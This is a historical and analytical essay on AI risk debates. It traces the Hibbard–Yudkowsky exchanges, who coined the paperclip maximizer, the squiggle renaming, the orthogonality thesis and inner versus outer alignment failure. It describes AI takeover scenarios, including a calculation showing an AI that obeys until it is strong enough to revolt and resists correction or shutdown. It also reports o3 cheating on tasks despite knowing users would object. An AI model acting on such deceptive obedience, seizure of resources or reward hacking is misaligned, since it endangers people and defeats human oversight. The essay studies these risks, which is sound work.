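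On 9 May 2003, in *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (Hibbard, 2003), Hibbard told the SL4 mailing list that the Singularity Institute had neglected politics. He argued that the dangerous AIs would run on computers costing five billion dollars, not five thousand, and would belong to corporations and governments. Corporations would build AIs that valued profit, and governments would build AIs that valued political and military power. He thought only a strong public movement could force corporations and governments to protect everybody's interests, through regulation and an agency to enforce it.

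He also had technical objections. The institute's guidelines required an AI to respect its programmers' "intentions" and correct "mistaken" goals, but they gave no rigorous standard for either, so a wealthy owner could interpret both to suit itself. The institute's definition of Friendliness required detailed knowledge of human minds that only a superintelligence would have, so it was unclear what should guide the AI before it became superintelligent. He thought the institute's theory of intelligence relied too much on reasoning about probabilities and too little on learning from experience.

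Yudkowsky replied the next day that few people wanted to destroy the world on purpose, and that the real danger was somebody doing it by accident. He said that people who fought over an AI's values without knowing how to give it any were "simply fighting over who gets to commit suicide". He didn't think regulators could help, because he could not write rules that would make a project safe unless its researchers already understood the problem well enough to write the rules themselves. He admitted that the theory in *Creating Friendly AI* was incomplete. He also wrote that he was concerned with "FOOMgoing AIs", five years before his debate with Hanson made "foom" familiar.

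On 26 May Hibbard largely accepted Goertzel's suggestion that the two sides disagreed mainly about takeoff speed. He expected years or decades between the first intelligent machines and the singularity, which would give a frightened public time to demand regulation. He agreed that worrying about regulation would be pointless if the change came too fast for governments to act. He thought a ban would be impossible to enforce, but that unregulated AI would almost certainly be unsafe. It would be up to designers to satisfy the regulators, as with other dangerous technologies, and the government might start its own project on the scale of the Manhattan Project.

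Hibbard was angrier about the institute's attitude to ordinary voters. Its "contempt for the democratic process" reminded him of debates with Marxists in the 1960s and 1970s. In *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines* (Hibbard, 2005), he still called for a broad political movement to regulate the motives of machines.

Hibbard correctly predicted who would own the most powerful AI and that politicians would get involved once machines began to show real intelligence. Yudkowsky was right that a law cannot produce a safe design if nobody knows how to make one. These views are compatible, and regulation may be even more necessary if competing companies are all working on a problem that none of them has solved.

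### Smiling faces

Their technical dispute was about what a machine would learn from examples of happy people. *Magical Categories*, a 2008 essay by Yudkowsky, quotes the 2001 proposal, in which simple machines would first learn to recognize happiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then hard-wire the result into more intelligent machines as their "innate emotional values".

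On 29 May 2003, Yudkowsky objected that a machine could satisfy this goal with a drug that made everyone euphoric, or with "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins". The design would seem to work as long as the machine lacked the power to replace people with mannequins, or thought it would lose the fight. He also told Hibbard that if he were inclined to propose regulations, he would prohibit Hibbard's "invariably fatal" architecture. Hibbard replied the next day that prohibiting reinforcement learning "would ensure safety by eliminating intelligence".

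By June 2006 the example had changed from mannequins to smiley faces. In a draft chapter for a book on global catastrophic risks, published in 2008, Yudkowsky used the 2001 article as a case of technical failure and described a galaxy full of tiny molecular smiley faces. On 5 June, Hibbard (2006) complained that Yudkowsky was assuming a poor implementation. He argued that a superintelligence would recognize human expressions better than people do, so such pictures would not fool it. In his view the example showed only what a badly trained recognizer would do and did not count against the idea of valuing happiness. He had also abandoned hard-wired recognition by 2004 and now wanted the machine to keep learning.

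On 12 June, Yudkowsky answered that a superintelligence could easily tell a smiley face from a person but might still count both as happiness. He compared this with a much-told story, possibly a legend, about a neural network that the US Army trained to find camouflaged tanks. The network learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones instead, because the weather separated the training photographs just as well as the tanks did.

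In Yudkowsky's own example, an AI learns from three human smiles, labeled good, and twelve pictures of dogs, cats, boats and a car, labeled bad. The rules "human smile" and "anything shaped like a smile" both fit all fifteen examples. Later, the AI meets eighteen new things, including two human smiles and three smiley faces, and the two rules classify the smiley faces differently. There are 2¹⁸, or 262,144, possible ways to label the new items, and the old labels alone do not rule out any of them. The AI needs something else to reach the intended rule, and Yudkowsky argued that more computing power would not supply it, because the pictures do not contain the information needed to identify that rule.

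On 15 June, Hibbard replied that people constantly rely on shared classifications and nearly all agree that a smiley face is not a human being. He argued that an AI rewarded for agreeing with them would learn to classify things as they do. But Yudkowsky had already argued that the new reward had the same problem, because a machine that sought people's approval might fill space with tiny speakers chirping "Yes! Good job!"

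Hibbard also thought the scenario was inconsistent, because the machine in it was intelligent enough to rule the world but not to recognize a person. In *Reply to AIRisk* (Hibbard, 2006), he accused Yudkowsky of confusing reinforcement learning in general with one kind of neural network.

Hibbard had worked on other details of how to value happiness. Suppose three people have happiness scores of 8, 8 and 2 out of 10, an average of 6. A machine that maximized the average could raise it to 8 by killing the unhappy person. Hibbard wanted the machine to keep counting the dead person at the lowest possible value. If that value is 0, killing the person lowers the average to 5.3, so the machine has no reason to do it. Yudkowsky compared such refinements to rearranging deck chairs on the *Titanic*. The comparison was unfair because the rule does solve a real problem, but the rule can't protect anybody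 if the machine has learned to count smiley faces as people.

Yudkowsky showed that a machine's good behavior on training examples does not reveal which goal it has learned, and that greater intelligence will not necessarily correct a wrong goal. Training might still produce the intended goal, so he did not show that reinforcement learning is always fatal. Hibbard was right that intelligent machines would learn to recognize people and their feelings, and his switch to continued learning removed a weakness of his first proposal. But he assumed that a machine able to understand what people mean would also be motivated by it. The behavior of o3 is evidence against that assumption, because the model could recognize that users did not want it to cheat and still cheated.

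Both men had changed their views since 2001. Hibbard no longer defended hard-wired recognition, but he still doubted that it must end in disaster. Yudkowsky wrote that he could not think offhand of any positive proposal in *Creating Friendly AI* that he would still call correct, though some of its criticisms of other methods held up. Hibbard's book *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) accepts Omohundro's argument that an AI will protect itself and seek resources, even by taking them from people.

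## Who first described the paperclip maximizer

The oldest known mention of an AI whose only goal is paperclips is in a message Yudkowsky sent to the Extropians list on 11 March 2003. A paper Bostrom presented that summer contains the oldest known description of what such an AI would do. Nobody has shown whether either man got the example from the other.

### Two texts from 2003

Yudkowsky mentioned paperclips while arguing about hostile AIs. Somebody had apparently credited superintelligent machines with admirable qualities, and Yudkowsky doubted that hostile ones would have them. He wrote that he would be less disturbed if he expected hostile AIs to have any of "those qualities" apart from "pure computational intelligence devoted to manufacturing an infinite number of paperclips". In the same thread he gave AIXI-tl as an example of a system that would be "superhumanly effectual, unalterably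 hostile, and nonsentient". AIXI-tl is AI theorist Marcus Hutter's mathematical recipe for an AI that seeks as much reward as possible with a limited amount of computing. Yudkowsky did not explain in the paperclip sentence how an AI would come to have the goal of making paperclips or what would happen to people if it did.

Bostrom used the example twice in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The first time, he was showing that artificial minds need not have human motives. A superintelligence could have as its only goal "something completely arbitrary, such as to manufacture as many paperclips as possible", and it would resist any attempt to change that goal. The second time, he was discussing risks. A "well-meaning team of programmers" makes a big mistake in designing the goal system, and the machine turns "first all of earth and then increasing portions of space into paperclip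 manufacturing facilities". He thought a subtler mistake might lead to a false utopia that people would now judge desirable but that had lost something essential to human flourishing.

Bostrom therefore supplied a cause and an outcome that Yudkowsky's sentence lacks. Yudkowsky mentioned the idea earlier, but if describing a thought experiment means telling what happens in it, Bostrom's description is the earliest found so far. Neither man used the phrase "paperclip maximizer" in these passages.

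### Which came first?

Most of the detailed chronology comes from a web forum comment by someone who had asked Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to research the question. According to Claude's report, Bostrom presented his paper at a conference in Baden-Baden, Germany, that ran from 28 July to 2 August 2003. An archived copy of his homepage from 29 July does not list the paper, but one from 5 August does. If these dates are right, Yudkowsky's message came about four and a half months before the conference.

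The heading of Bostrom's paper confirms that it appeared in a volume of conference proceedings in 2003, but gives no month. The online text is labelled "slightly revised", but Bostrom is unlikely to have added the paperclips after the conference. A PDF copy that still has older web addresses for Yudkowsky's pages contains the same two passages, and Claude reported that archived copies of the web version from August 2003, December 2003 and April 2004 were identical. Bostrom would therefore have had to add the example within days of the conference. The printed proceedings would show whether he did.

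Comparing publication dates is a little unfair to Bostrom, because people send list messages as soon as they have written them, whereas conference organizers usually want papers weeks or months in advance. The conference opened 139 days after Yudkowsky sent his message. If Bostrom had already submitted his paper when Yudkowsky sent the message, Bostrom wrote about paperclips first.

In his list of references, Bostrom dated *Creating Friendly AI* to 2003, although Yudkowsky had published it in June 2001. Perhaps he gave the year he consulted the web page, which would mean he was still working on the paper in 2003. That makes a version finished in 2002 slightly less likely, but he could still have written the paperclip passages before 11 March.

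Claude found no mention of paperclips on either list before March 2003. Discussion on SL4 had begun by 15 February 2004, not in June 2004 as Claude concluded. On that February day, Yudkowsky was arguing there with a subscriber, Keith Henson, about an AI that transforms "everything in sight into paperclips". Henson suggested that the AI might think about what paper clips are for, branch out into report covers, and end up making magnetic media. Yudkowsky replied, "What does it matter so long as there are paperclips?" Neither explained in this exchange where the example came from.

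Since Claude missed that message, it could have missed an older one too. Suppose somebody starts out thinking that an older message is as likely as not to exist. If a search had a 90% chance of finding it, a failed search should lower that person's estimate from 50% to about 9%. If the search had only a 50% chance, the estimate should fall to 33%. Spelling may also be a problem, because Henson wrote "paper clips" as two words, and a search for one spelling can miss the other. (That does not explain why Claude missed the February message, which contains both.)

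### What Yudkowsky remembers

In 2018 the writer Sam Harris asked Yudkowsky on a podcast whether the thought experiment came from Bostrom. "As far as I know, it's me," Yudkowsky answered, according to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's transcript, *Sam Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky on "AI: Racing Toward the Brink"* (2018). He added, "It could still be Bostrom." Yudkowsky said that someone he had asked about the idea's origin had searched the archives of the mailing list where it plausibly originated. If it did originate there, he said, he was the first to say "paperclips".

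This claim is more careful than his first answer. Searching a list can show who mentioned paperclips first there, but it can't rule out an earlier draft by Bostrom or an earlier private conversation.

Yudkowsky also recalled using the example to answer somebody who had asked what right people had to constrain minds smarter than themselves, since those minds would surely create something worthwhile. He said he had feared an AI with a "randomly rolled utility function", best satisfied by a tiny molecular shape that happened to look like a paperclip. He gave much the same account on Twitter in December 2018.

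The March 2003 message fits part of this recollection, since Yudkowsky does seem to be answering someone with a high opinion of superintelligent machines. But neither the known sentence nor his exchange with Henson eleven months later mentions molecules or a randomly chosen goal. Henson's joke about switching from metal to plastic depends on the paperclips being ordinary ones, and Yudkowsky did not correct him.

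An older message may fit better. In February 2023 Yudkowsky offered $200 to anyone who could find the message in which he first wrote about losing control of an AI's utility function and ending up with tiny molecules shaped like paperclips. He thought he had probably sent it to Extropians or SL4. Nobody appears to have announced finding it. The offer suggests he either did not know about the March 2003 message or did not think it was the one he remembered.

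He may also have combined two memories. His reply to Hibbard of 29 May 2003 mentioned tiny manufactured mannequins, and by 2006 he was writing about molecular smiley faces. After fifteen years, he could easily have remembered the paperclips as being just as small. In that case he could still have been the first to mention paperclips, even if he never sent the message he remembers.

Yudkowsky does not seem to have relied heavily on the example in the spring of 2003. His long reply to Hibbard of 10 May, about people destroying the world by accident, doesn't mention paperclips, though they would have suited it. This is weak evidence, because nobody uses the same example every time. He sent the reply to a separate list about general AI as well as to SL4, so an older message mentioning paperclips could also be on that list.

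### Older versions of the idea

The idea behind the example is older than either text. Good described his machine with a pointless goal in 1970, more than thirty years before the first known mention of paperclips.

When Bostrom and Yudkowsky argued about moral drives for superintelligences in December 1998, Yudkowsky said it would be wrong to make sure they were kind to people, and compared doing so to torturing children to death. Bostrom answered that people should protect their own survival even if doing so were slightly immoral. He called this "a wise moral insurance policy", because if human life turned out to have great moral value, letting a selfish superintelligence destroy it would be hundreds of times worse than what Hitler did.

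Bostrom came closer to the paperclip scenario on 27 March 1999. Another subscriber, Billy Brown, could not imagine that a "Power", the list's word for a vastly superhuman being, would care about anything as prosaic as its supply of atoms. Bostrom asked why not, and argued that if the Power benefited even slightly from using our atoms, everybody could end up dead unless people had made sure that it was ethical.

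Yudkowsky made a similar point eighteen months later. Jon Reeves had asked what motive a superintelligence could have for spending so much time and energy on exterminating several billion people. On 7 September 2000, Yudkowsky replied that it would have none. The danger was that it would see no particular difference between people and other matter and would "use us for spare parts". Reeves also expected an AI to value diversity, as most intelligent beings do. Yudkowsky asked why "an arbitrary piece of source code" would start to value it.

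By then Yudkowsky no longer believed that superintelligences would be good of their own accord. In December 2004, he called his earlier belief in their "inevitable benevolence" a mistake and explained how he thought he had come to make it. His parents and others had kept telling him that intelligence had nothing to do with morality. He thought this was false of humans, and arguing against it had prepared him to make the opposite mistake about AI.

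In his Riemann example of 2001, an AI with one harmless-sounding goal uses up the Solar System, which is already most of the later scenario. The 2003 texts seem mainly to have added a goal with almost no value, since many mathematicians would have been glad of a proof of the Riemann hypothesis but hardly anybody would want a universe full of paperclips. By then either man could easily have thought of that change.

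### Four explanations

Who wrote about paperclips first is a separate question from whether Yudkowsky or Bostrom influenced the other. Even if Yudkowsky was first by several months, Bostrom could have invented the example independently.

| Explanation | What must have happened | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom got it from Yudkowsky | He saw or heard of the March message, or an older one, before finishing his paper | A draft from before March with a different example |
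| Yudkowsky got it from Bostrom | He read a draft or heard Bostrom use the example before 11 March | A draft from before then that mentions paperclips, and a sign that Yudkowsky had seen it |
| It came up in a private conversation | The two talked or wrote to each other about it by March 2003 | E-mails or chat logs |
| Each invented it | Both happened to choose paperclips | Separate notes showing how each chose the example |

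If the two men invented the example independently, they both chose paperclips by coincidence, and it is hard to know how unlikely that was. Suppose one in twenty writers who needed a pointless product would pick paperclips. Two independent inventors would then match one time in twenty, while a match would be certain if the example had passed between them. Someone who initially thought independent invention four times as likely as a shared origin should now think a shared origin five times as likely as independent invention. But paperclips are an obvious choice of a cheap, dull object. If one in four writers would pick them, the same person should think the two explanations equally likely.

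The wording is slight further evidence of a shared origin. Both men wrote of "manufacturing" paperclips, though "making" would have been at least as natural. But the verb suits a factory product, so they could easily have chosen it independently.

Bostrom may have taken the paperclip example from someone else, even though he credited nobody for it. He cited Yudkowsky for the AI box experiment and for friendliness as the top goal, but gave no citation when he argued that a friendly superintelligence would not deliberately get rid of its friendliness. Yudkowsky had made that argument at length in *Creating Friendly AI*, and Bostrom called it "elementary". If he did not think an argument needed a citation, he may well have felt the same about a short example. He might also have read about paperclips on the list and forgotten where he had seen them.

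It is harder to tell who took the example from whom, if either did. Bostrom could have read it in a public message on a list where he had posted, while Yudkowsky would have needed an unpublished draft or a conversation. A participant in the forum discussion thought Yudkowsky had given no context because he was referring to Bostrom's paper. But the paper was not yet public, so most people on the list could not have recognized the reference, and they could understand the idea of an AI devoted to paperclips without knowing the paper.

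On present evidence, it is somewhat more likely that the example had a single origin than that Bostrom and Yudkowsky each invented it, and Yudkowsky is the more likely source. A dated draft of Bostrom's paper could reverse this conclusion. Bostrom's account of where he got the example would also help, but none has turned up. He was a guest in SL4's chat room on 18 September 2003, about six weeks after the paper went online. That was too late for the chat to be the source of the example, but somebody may have asked him about it there.

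### How reference pages changed the credit

For years, LessWrong credited Bostrom with first describing the paperclip maximizer. Its old wiki article, *Paperclip maximizer*, includes the words "First described by Bostrom (2003)" and quotes his phrase about the Earth and space. A bibliography entry, *paperclip maximizer* (2022), has the same credit, so LessWrong probably changed it that year or later.

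The revision history on LessWrong shows two changes to the credit. The first replaced Bostrom with "conversations between Yudkowsky and Bostrom (circa 2003)" and renamed the example "squiggle maximizer". The second credited Yudkowsky alone, for mentioning it first on the Extropians list. Raymond Arnold appears to have made both changes, judging by the edit lengths in the history of the Alignment Forum's *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")*.

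The sentence about conversations cited no source. It might have come from someone who knew both men, or been a guess at how to share the credit. The editor later removed it, so there is little reason to rely on it.

The LessWrong entry now reads "First mentioned by Yudkowsky", which agrees with the oldest message found. But the editor also changed what the credit was for by replacing "described" with "mentioned". Bostrom may still have been the first to describe the paperclip maximizer, even though Yudkowsky mentioned it earlier, so the entry could credit both.

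## What the paperclip maximizer shows, and the change to squiggles

Neither of the 2003 texts defined an AI that wants paperclips. Yudkowsky and others later did so in an entry on the Alignment Forum. An *expected paperclip maximizer* takes whichever action it believes will lead to the most paperclips. More exactly, its *utility*, the score it gives to an outcome, is linear in the number of paperclips times the number of seconds each one lasts, over the lifetime of the universe. If an outcome contains *n* paperclips that last *t*₁, *t*₂, …, *t*ₙ seconds, then

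*U* = *t*₁ + *t*₂ + … + *t*ₙ

For each action, the AI averages *U* over the outcomes it thinks possible, weighted by likelihood, and takes the action with the highest average. One paperclip that lasts ten seconds counts as much as ten that last one second each. Among the actions whose consequences it has worked out, the AI only has to prefer the one from which it expects more paperclips; it doesn't have to examine every possible action.

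### Obeying or revolting

Suppose the AI runs a factory for its makers. If it obeys them, it will certainly make a billion one-gram paperclips. It could instead try to seize control of the planet, with a one-in-a-million chance of success. If it fails, its makers shut it down and it makes none. If it succeeds, it can use the Earth's iron, about 2 × 10²⁷ grams. Assume every paperclip lasts equally long, so only the number matters.

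| Action | Chance of success | Paperclips if it succeeds | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obey | 100% | 10⁹ | 10⁹ |
| Revolt now | 0.0001% | 2 × 10²⁷ | 2 × 10²¹ |
| Obey for now, revolt when stronger | 50% | 2 × 10²⁷ | 10²⁷ |

Revolting now is worth two trillion times as much to the AI as obeying forever. Obeying would be better only if the chance of a successful revolt were below one in two billion billion. But waiting is better still if the AI expects its chances to improve, so it might behave like a loyal factory manager for years. Bostrom made this point in a 2012 paper, writing that such an agent might promote human welfare as long as that served its goal, but that its behavior "would instantly take a sinister turn" once it expected to gain more from destroying people.

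The table doesn't count people, so its totals would be the same even if the revolt killed all eight billion of them. The AI would do the same arithmetic on an uninhabited planet, except that it would rate its chance of success higher. An adult's body contains about four grams of iron, so all of humanity would supply roughly 30 billion paperclips. That is more than the obedient factory would make, but a negligible share of what the planet would supply. People therefore matter to this AI mainly because they might stop it. Yudkowsky's well-known summary is that the AI neither hates you nor loves you, but you are made of atoms it can use for something else.

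The AI is reckless because the value it places on paperclips is linear. If it instead valued every tenfold increase in paperclips equally, a billion paperclips would score 9, the Earth's iron would score 27.3, and a failed revolt that left one paperclip would score 0. This AI would revolt only if its chance of success were above 9/27.3, or 33%. It would still be dangerous once it was strong enough, but it wouldn't risk everything on a tiny chance of success. Caring less about the distant future would make less difference. Bostrom argued that an AI that gives less weight to later resources also gives less weight to the later effort of collecting them, so it would still go on expanding.

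### What the story needs

The story ends in catastrophe only if a highly intelligent AI's sole ultimate goal is to make paperclips. The AI must also pursue the convergent subgoals that Yudkowsky described in 2001, such as acquiring resources, and be capable enough to defeat everyone who tries to stop it. Finally, people must have failed to correct its goal before then.

The example gives an argument for only one of these premises, the one about subgoals. Once we accept the AI's goal, we can work out that it would want matter and energy and would resist any change to the goal. The story makes the first premise easier to believe, but being able to imagine such a mind doesn't prove that one could exist. The story assumes the other two premises.

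The outcome depends most on how capable the AI is assumed to be. An older version of LessWrong's entry on the paperclip maximizer, preserved in the Alignment Forum's revision history, described one with roughly human intelligence. It might collect paperclips, earn money to buy them, or start manufacturing them, none of which would threaten anybody. The current entry suggests that an AI might not need an intelligence explosion to take over. If society had already handed most of its work to machines, a barely intelligent enough AI might gain control of the rest through some narrow trick. Much of its power would then come from how people had arranged their economy.

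A paperclip maximizer's only goal, by definition, is to make paperclips, so it has no reason to accept correction or to shut down when told to. Its makers have in effect built it without an off switch, though other AIs might still stop it.

In March 2016, Yudkowsky laid out the argument in numbered steps and asked the economist Bryan Caplan which ones he denied. Caplan agreed that AIs are not automatically nice and that a paperclip maximizer would treat people as a source of atoms. He didn't find a rapid gain in capability plausible, and thought Hanson had won the "foom" debate. He also thought "not automatically nice" was a flimsy reason to worry, since it is true of people too, and that Yudkowsky's conclusion needed the stronger premise that AIs have a real chance of being *dangerously* un-nice. He accepted that premise, but only because he thought governments would build such AIs on purpose.

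Caplan was right that the paperclip maximizer gives no estimate of how likely a catastrophe is. It shows only that one is possible without malice. One of his readers argued that we should expect accidents as well as deliberate misuse, because every large program ever written has had bugs. The reader had fixed many, always by restarting the machine and restoring a backup, and pointed out that we can't do either with the universe.

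### The orthogonality thesis

In his 2012 paper, Bostrom named the first premise the *orthogonality thesis*, the claim that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. "Orthogonal" means at right angles. Bostrom imagined a graph with intelligence on one axis and final goals on the other, where nearly every point represents a possible mind. Besides the paperclip maximizer, his examples include an AI whose only goal is to count the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay.

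By "intelligence" he meant skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. The thesis is fairly easy to accept on that definition, because a good planner can plan for any goal. He allowed some exceptions. A very simple mind may not have enough memory to hold a complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid would probably not stay intelligent for long.

The philosopher David Hume held that beliefs never move anyone to act without some desire. If he was right, learning more facts would not by itself give an AI new goals. Bostrom welcomed this support but argued that he did not need it. Even if some beliefs can motivate action on their own, an AI might have desires strong enough to override them, or might become extremely intelligent without forming those beliefs.

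He used an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit to separate intelligence from rationality in a fuller sense. Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pains as most people do, except that he is indifferent to pain on any future Tuesday. The man would choose agony on a Tuesday over a slight ache on a Wednesday. Perhaps this makes him irrational, but he could still be brilliant at arranging for all his suffering to fall on Tuesdays. Similarly, there might be moral truths that any fully rational being would follow, and a superintelligence could be a superb planner and still lack what it needs to grasp them.

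The thesis is about what is possible. It does not imply that all goals are equally likely, or that a mind trained on human writing is as likely to want paperclips as to want friends. Bostrom made a separate claim about likelihood, that an AI with a simple goal would be easier to build than one with humanlike values. The claim was reasonable if programmers had to write the goal themselves. It is less obviously true of language models, because they learn a lot about human values from their training text and nobody knows how to make them reliably pursue a single simple goal.

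### How an AI might come to want paperclips

An *outer alignment failure* happens when people give an AI the wrong goal, and an *inner alignment failure* happens when an AI ends up with a goal other than the one it was trained for. Evan Hubinger and colleagues introduced these terms in 2019, so neither Bostrom nor Yudkowsky could have had them in mind in 2003.

A LessWrong post, *the flaw in the paperclip maximizer thought experiment*, explains the difference with a story. John asks his superintelligent AI, Mary, for as many paperclips as she can get. She empties his bank account, trades Bitcoin, opens factories, melts down the Eiffel Tower and kills everyone, because people might switch her off before she has finished. This is an outer failure, and John could have avoided it by asking for a hundred paperclips and adding sensible limits. In the other version, John asks for ten paperclips,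 or for a holiday in Bali, and Mary ignores him and makes mountains of paperclips. More careful wording wouldn't have helped him, because some quirk of her training left her wanting paperclips.

Most people know the first version. It makes the AI sound like a genie that grants wishes too literally, and *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* does end its discussion of the risks with a warning to be careful what we wish for. But Bostrom's programmers do not ask for paperclips. They end up with a machine that wants them through a mistake in the goal system, which he did not describe. The same paper even suggests a remedy for badly worded wishes, which is to have the superintelligence help work out what we really meant. (This works only if the superintelligence already wants to give us what we meant.)

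The random-looking goal that Yudkowsky later said he had feared is closer to an inner failure. Evolution is a rough precedent. It selected our ancestors for leaving descendants, but people ended up wanting sex and sweet food, and later invented contraceptives and artificial sweeteners.

| Telling | What the makers aim for | What the AI pursues | Kind of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| The popular story | Some paperclips | As many paperclips as possible | Outer |
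| Bostrom, 2003 | Not stated | Paperclips | Usually read as outer, but the text fits either |
| Yudkowsky's later account | Something useful, unrelated to paperclips | Tiny molecules that happen to look like paperclips | Inner |

The molecules are tiny because the AI is trying to make as many of the things it values as it can from the matter it has. Suppose training has left it valuing a certain bent shape, whatever the size. A steel paperclip with this shape weighs about a gram, while a gram of carbon would make about 5 × 10¹⁹ molecules of the same shape, each built from a thousand atoms. Once the AI could build these molecules, it would have no reason to make steel paperclips.

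In his March 2003 message, Yudkowsky didn't say how the AI got its goal, so we can't tell which failure he had in mind. He added that the goal's seeming "stupid" to us "relies on our full moral architectures". An AI without human values would have no grounds for finding it stupid. This is the orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom named nine years later, and it applies however the AI came to want paperclips.

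### The renaming

LessWrong and the Alignment Forum share a longer entry on the subject, now titled "Squiggle Maximizer (formerly 'Paperclip maximizer')". Its revision history gives the order of the edits but not their dates. Raymond Arnold changed the name in the first of his two edits, which came just before one by Ryan Greenblatt. A copy of the LessWrong entry dates Greenblatt's edit to 5 April 2023, so the renaming is older than that. People had probably begun objecting to the new name by mid-March, since their comments come before a notice about a post of 14 March. Yudkowsky's complaint on Twitter in October 2022 that people misunderstood the example may have prompted the change.

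A historical note in the Alignment Forum entry gives the reason for the change to squiggles. Many people took the story to be about an AI told to make paperclips, and concluded that the danger lay in giving the wrong order. According to the note, Yudkowsky has since said that he originally intended the lesson to be about inner failure. The editor did not rewrite the whole entry to match, so it begins with an AI that collects molecular squiggles, but a paragraph later the AI is improving its own intelligence to make more paperclips.

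Some contributors objected to the new title in the entry's discussion on LessWrong. One argued that the paperclip maximizer and the squiggle maximizer are different ideas with different implications, and that a shared origin wouldn't determine what the words mean now. The contributor granted that the new title might make more people aware of squiggles. Another thought the paperclip story was a good way to introduce newcomers to the subject, even though nobody believes it will literally happen. To this contributor, the squiggle maximizer looked like a theory of what a real AI would do after killing everyone, but they had not seen any argument that squiggles were a more likely outcome than paperclips or anything else.

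Defenders of the new name argue that the old one keeps teaching the wrong lesson. Someone who thinks the danger lies in careless orders will try to write better ones, which does nothing about an AI that never adopted its orders as a goal. Another contributor thought the line between the two ideas was arbitrary. This view has some merit, because an ordinary paperclip maximizer could turn into a squiggle maximizer. If its makers forgot to specify a minimum size, it would get more paperclips from its iron by shrinking them to the smallest object that still counted as one.

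The objectors have the better argument about the title. Outer and inner failures need different remedies, so it helps to have a name for each. By 2023, "paperclip maximizer" also had a settled public meaning that editing a wiki could not change. But the historical note is useful, because readers of the older discussions need to know that some people meant squiggles when they wrote "paperclips".

It is also unclear how often an inner failure would lead to squiggles. A contributor asked whether every superintelligence with a goal its makers never intended was supposed to want them, or only some. In another discussion, someone who took the idea seriously guessed one in four, but said they had never considered the question before that day and might be off by a factor of ten or a hundred. The others might want something larger and more complicated, such as giant mechanical clocks, with much the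 same result for people.

### "Nobody would build it"

According to the entry's historical note, the inventors of the example picked paperclips partly because nobody was likely to build a superintelligence to make as many of them as possible, and because paperclips, unlike curing cancer or winning a war, don't arouse strong feelings. The inventors would therefore agree with the most common objection, that no company would create a superintelligence and give it that goal.

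One reply is to substitute a goal that people might really choose. An AI whose only goal was to eliminate cancer could do so by killing everyone who might ever get it. This answers the complaint about paperclips, but the example still depends on a careless instruction, and developers could reasonably say that they would never leave the patients' survival out of the goal.

A second reply is that some people would choose a terrible goal deliberately. In May 2023 a reader of LWN, a news site about Linux and free software, mentioned ChaosGPT, a program built from a language model and instructed to destroy humanity. ChaosGPT achieved nothing, but the reader expected deliberately harmful goals to be a much bigger problem than accidental ones. Caplan's worry about governments also concerns misuse, which would remain a danger even if developers could give an AI exactly the goal they wanted.

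The inner version avoids the objection because nobody in it tries to build a paperclip maximizer. But it needs evidence that training is likely to produce goals so far from the intended ones, which a thought experiment can't supply. People who hear only the factory version may reasonably dismiss it, and then wrongly dismiss the rest of the subject too.

### Wouldn't it know better?

Others object that a mind intelligent enough to conquer the world would see that its goal was silly. *Bostrom's Basilisk*, a November 2017 Rhizome essay, questions whether such an AI would still be unable to interpret its creators' intentions. It also argues that an AI able to seize the means of production would almost certainly recognize the value of an intelligence so different from its own.

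The first of these points is correct, but it doesn't make people safe. *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?*, a LessWrong post, responds to it with the example of an AI programmed to "make humans happy" that plans to put everyone on a drip of dopamine, a brain chemical associated with pleasure. When people protest, the AI listens, updates its beliefs, and understands that its programmers now regard the goal as a mistake. It carries on because its goal is still to make people happy, and that goal never included doing what its programmers wanted.

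The second point relies on an ambiguity in "recognize the value". A paperclip maximizer could learn that people are rare, complicated and precious to one another, as a burglar can know that a ring is precious to its owner, without gaining a motive to spare them. The objection works only if understanding what is valuable changes the AI's goals. Some philosophers think that moral understanding does this in people, and Bostrom's thesis doesn't refute them, since it shows only that a planner might function without such understanding.

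In April 2023, Greenblatt edited the entry and made a small concession to this side. The entry had said that human values don't emerge by themselves in a general optimization process. He changed this to "seem unlikely to" and added a footnote about the possibility that, in practice, capable minds do tend towards similar moral views. He also commented that human values are a small target among all possible minds, but a larger one among the minds that evolution tends to produce.

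### Language models and fixed goals

A newer objection is that the leading AI systems are nothing like the definition. Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in a huge body of text, then to be helpful and complete tasks. Nobody writes down a utility function for it, and it may act cautiously in one conversation and recklessly in the next.

Yudkowsky has replied to part of this. He says he gave the AI a single goal only because that makes the mechanics easier to explain, and that an AI with a hundred goals would be just as dangerous. Suppose an AI values both people and paperclips, and values each human life at a trillion paperclips. Taking the Earth's iron would kill eight billion people, a loss it counts as 8 × 10²¹ paperclips, but would gain it 2 × 10²⁷ paperclips, so it takes the iron. It would spare humanity only if it valued each life at more than 2.5 × 10¹⁷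 paperclips. This again depends on linear values, since an AI that cared less about each extra paperclip the more it had would be much more willing to leave people alone.

The deeper part of the objection is that a language model may have no stable goals at all. Some researchers who expect the worst agree that the first powerful minds will be a mess inside. But they argue that we can still describe a system as pursuing a goal if it can reliably force the future into some narrow outcome.

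Research from 2025 and 2026 partly supports each side. In 2025, METR found that OpenAI's o3 cheated in only about 30% of its attempts at one set of tasks. An AI that wanted nothing but a high score should have cheated almost every time it saw how to. Unless o3 overlooked the opportunity in most of its attempts, it had other tendencies that often kept it from cheating. Its behavior looks more like a bad habit that certain situations bring out than like a single goal pursued everywhere. But o3 could also tell that users would not want it to cheat, and critics of the thought experiment had found it hard to believe that an AI could understand what people want and not be moved to act on it.

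It is harder to tell whether this was an outer or an inner failure, because METR could see o3's behavior but not the training that produced it. If OpenAI's training gave high scores to cheating, o3 learned what it was rewarded for, and the failure was outer. If the training rewarded only honest work, and o3 generalized from that to pursuing high scores, the failure was inner.

Gallow's argument about agents with random desires also supports a weaker conclusion than the paperclip story's, since a mere tendency to keep one's options open need not lead to a takeover. Present models do not yet show that training produces anything with the fixed, unlimited desire in the definition. A better test would put the same model in many unrelated situations and check whether one set of values explains its choices in all of them.

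### Games, companies and a world of paperclips

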